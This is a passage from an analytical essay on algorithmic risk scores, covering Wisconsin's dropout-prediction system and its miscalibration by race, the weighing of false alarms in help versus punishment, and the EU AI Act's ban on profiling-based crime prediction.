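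One possible reason is that a risk score doesn't show how to help a student. Wisconsin's education department recommended that schools look at high-risk students first. But according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, the department didn't prescribe how to act on the scores, and nobody systematically recorded what help students received.

Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether the state needed individual scores at all. They trained one model on all the features and another only on facts about students' surroundings, such as the size of the school and the average income in the district. Each model picked the 11% of students it rated least likely to graduate on time. Of the students picked by the full model, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those picked by the other model.

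They argue that this difference hardly matters. In their test data, each model picked about 4,400 students. If help raises every student's chance of graduating by 5 percentage points, it produces about 220 more graduates in either group. This assumes that help works equally well for both groups. If help instead gets one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate on time to do so, the groups differ. The full model picked about 1,700 such students and the other about 1,400, so help would produce about 215 more graduates in the first group and 176 in the second. Perdomo and colleagues found no clear sign that the label's effect differed between kinds of students, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a difference.

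Targeting schools also requires less data about children and suits remedies that can't go to one student at a time, such as smaller classes. Dropouts are also concentrated, with just five schools accounting for 10% of the state's total. The main disadvantage is that targeting schools overlooks struggling students in good schools. Perdomo and colleagues also warn that the result may not apply in places where rich and poor students are less separated by district than in Wisconsin.

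The evaluation also found that Wisconsin's scores ranked students wrongly, because they were too low by a larger amount for White students than for non-White students. If the scores had been too low by the same amount for everyone, the order would not have changed, and a school could still have used them to decide whom to help first. But among students whose actual graduation rate was 80%, White students had scores of about 0.35 and non-White students about 0.6. A school that helped the students with the lowest scores first would therefore have helped White students before non-White students who were equally at risk.

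### When a false alarm does harm

The arguments for ranking and for more places both depend on false alarms doing little harm. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues assume they do none, and Perdomo restricts the analysis to goods that benefit most potential recipients. The acceptable amount of harm depends on how many flags are correct, by the same reasoning used to set the threshold for a risk score.

At the job centre, 30% of the people on the course need it, so the course does more good than harm if the harm to each person who doesn't need it is less than 0.3/0.7, or about 43%, of the benefit to each person who does. A training course probably meets that condition. If a court jailed people using a score with the same precision, 70% of them would not have committed a crime. To justify this, the court would have to believe that jailing one of those people does less than half as much harm as a crime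 prevented by jailing one of the others.

Help and punishment also differ in whether anyone has to be chosen. The 100 places on the course will go to somebody, so a better ranking is enough reason to change how the centre allocates them. A court has no fixed number of jail cells to fill and can release everyone the model flags. Doubling the precision of a score from 15% to 30% doesn't justify jailing anyone if 30% is still too low.

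Courts already jail people based on judges' predictions, though, and if they continue to, ranking defendants by risk more accurately could reduce the harm. A cautious court could use an algorithm only to release low-risk defendants whom a judge would have jailed. The algorithm would then cause no new wrongful detentions. But crime would probably rise a little, because the court would not offset the extra releases by jailing high-risk defendants whom judges now release.

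The same prediction can be used to burden someone or to help them. If a model predicts that a defendant will miss a court date, the court can jail the defendant or arrange a lift. If the prediction is wrong, a jailed defendant loses days or weeks of freedom, while one who is offered a lift loses almost nothing. Wang and colleagues demand more justification for burdens than for opportunities, and more when the consequences are severe or the person can't go elsewhere. They have little objection to a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday and sending those people advertisements.

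Labeling students as high-risk can harm them, even when the label is meant to get them help. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, a former Milwaukee student, who said of children with a high-risk label: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them." A few interviews can't show how common or serious this harm is. But if it is serious, flagging more students does more harm, which makes the case for screening widely with a weak score less convincing. Targeting whole schools would avoid singling out individual students.

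### The EU's ban on predicting crime from profiling

Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime based solely on profiling or on personality traits. Profiling here means, roughly, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. According to the law firm Freshfields, the aim is to ensure that people are judged on their actual behaviour. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment is already based on verifiable facts directly linked to the crime.

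As the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains, the ban doesn't prohibit crime prediction in general. A forecast of which streets will have burglaries, for example, doesn't assess a person. The word "solely" may also exclude tools that combine profiling with verified facts about what a defendant has done. Whether the ban would cover a tool like COMPAS, which uses past convictions as well as questionnaire answers, therefore depends on how regulators and courts interpret that word.

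The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce it since 2 August 2025. About a year after the ban took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions. The EU added to these prohibitions on 2 December 2026, but the addition concerns sexual images made with AI (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

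The ban applies regardless of a score's accuracy. A score based solely on profiling is illegal even if it is nearly always right, while a much less accurate score may be legal if it also uses verified facts about the person's conduct. The ban therefore can't protect defendants from inaccurate predictions in general.
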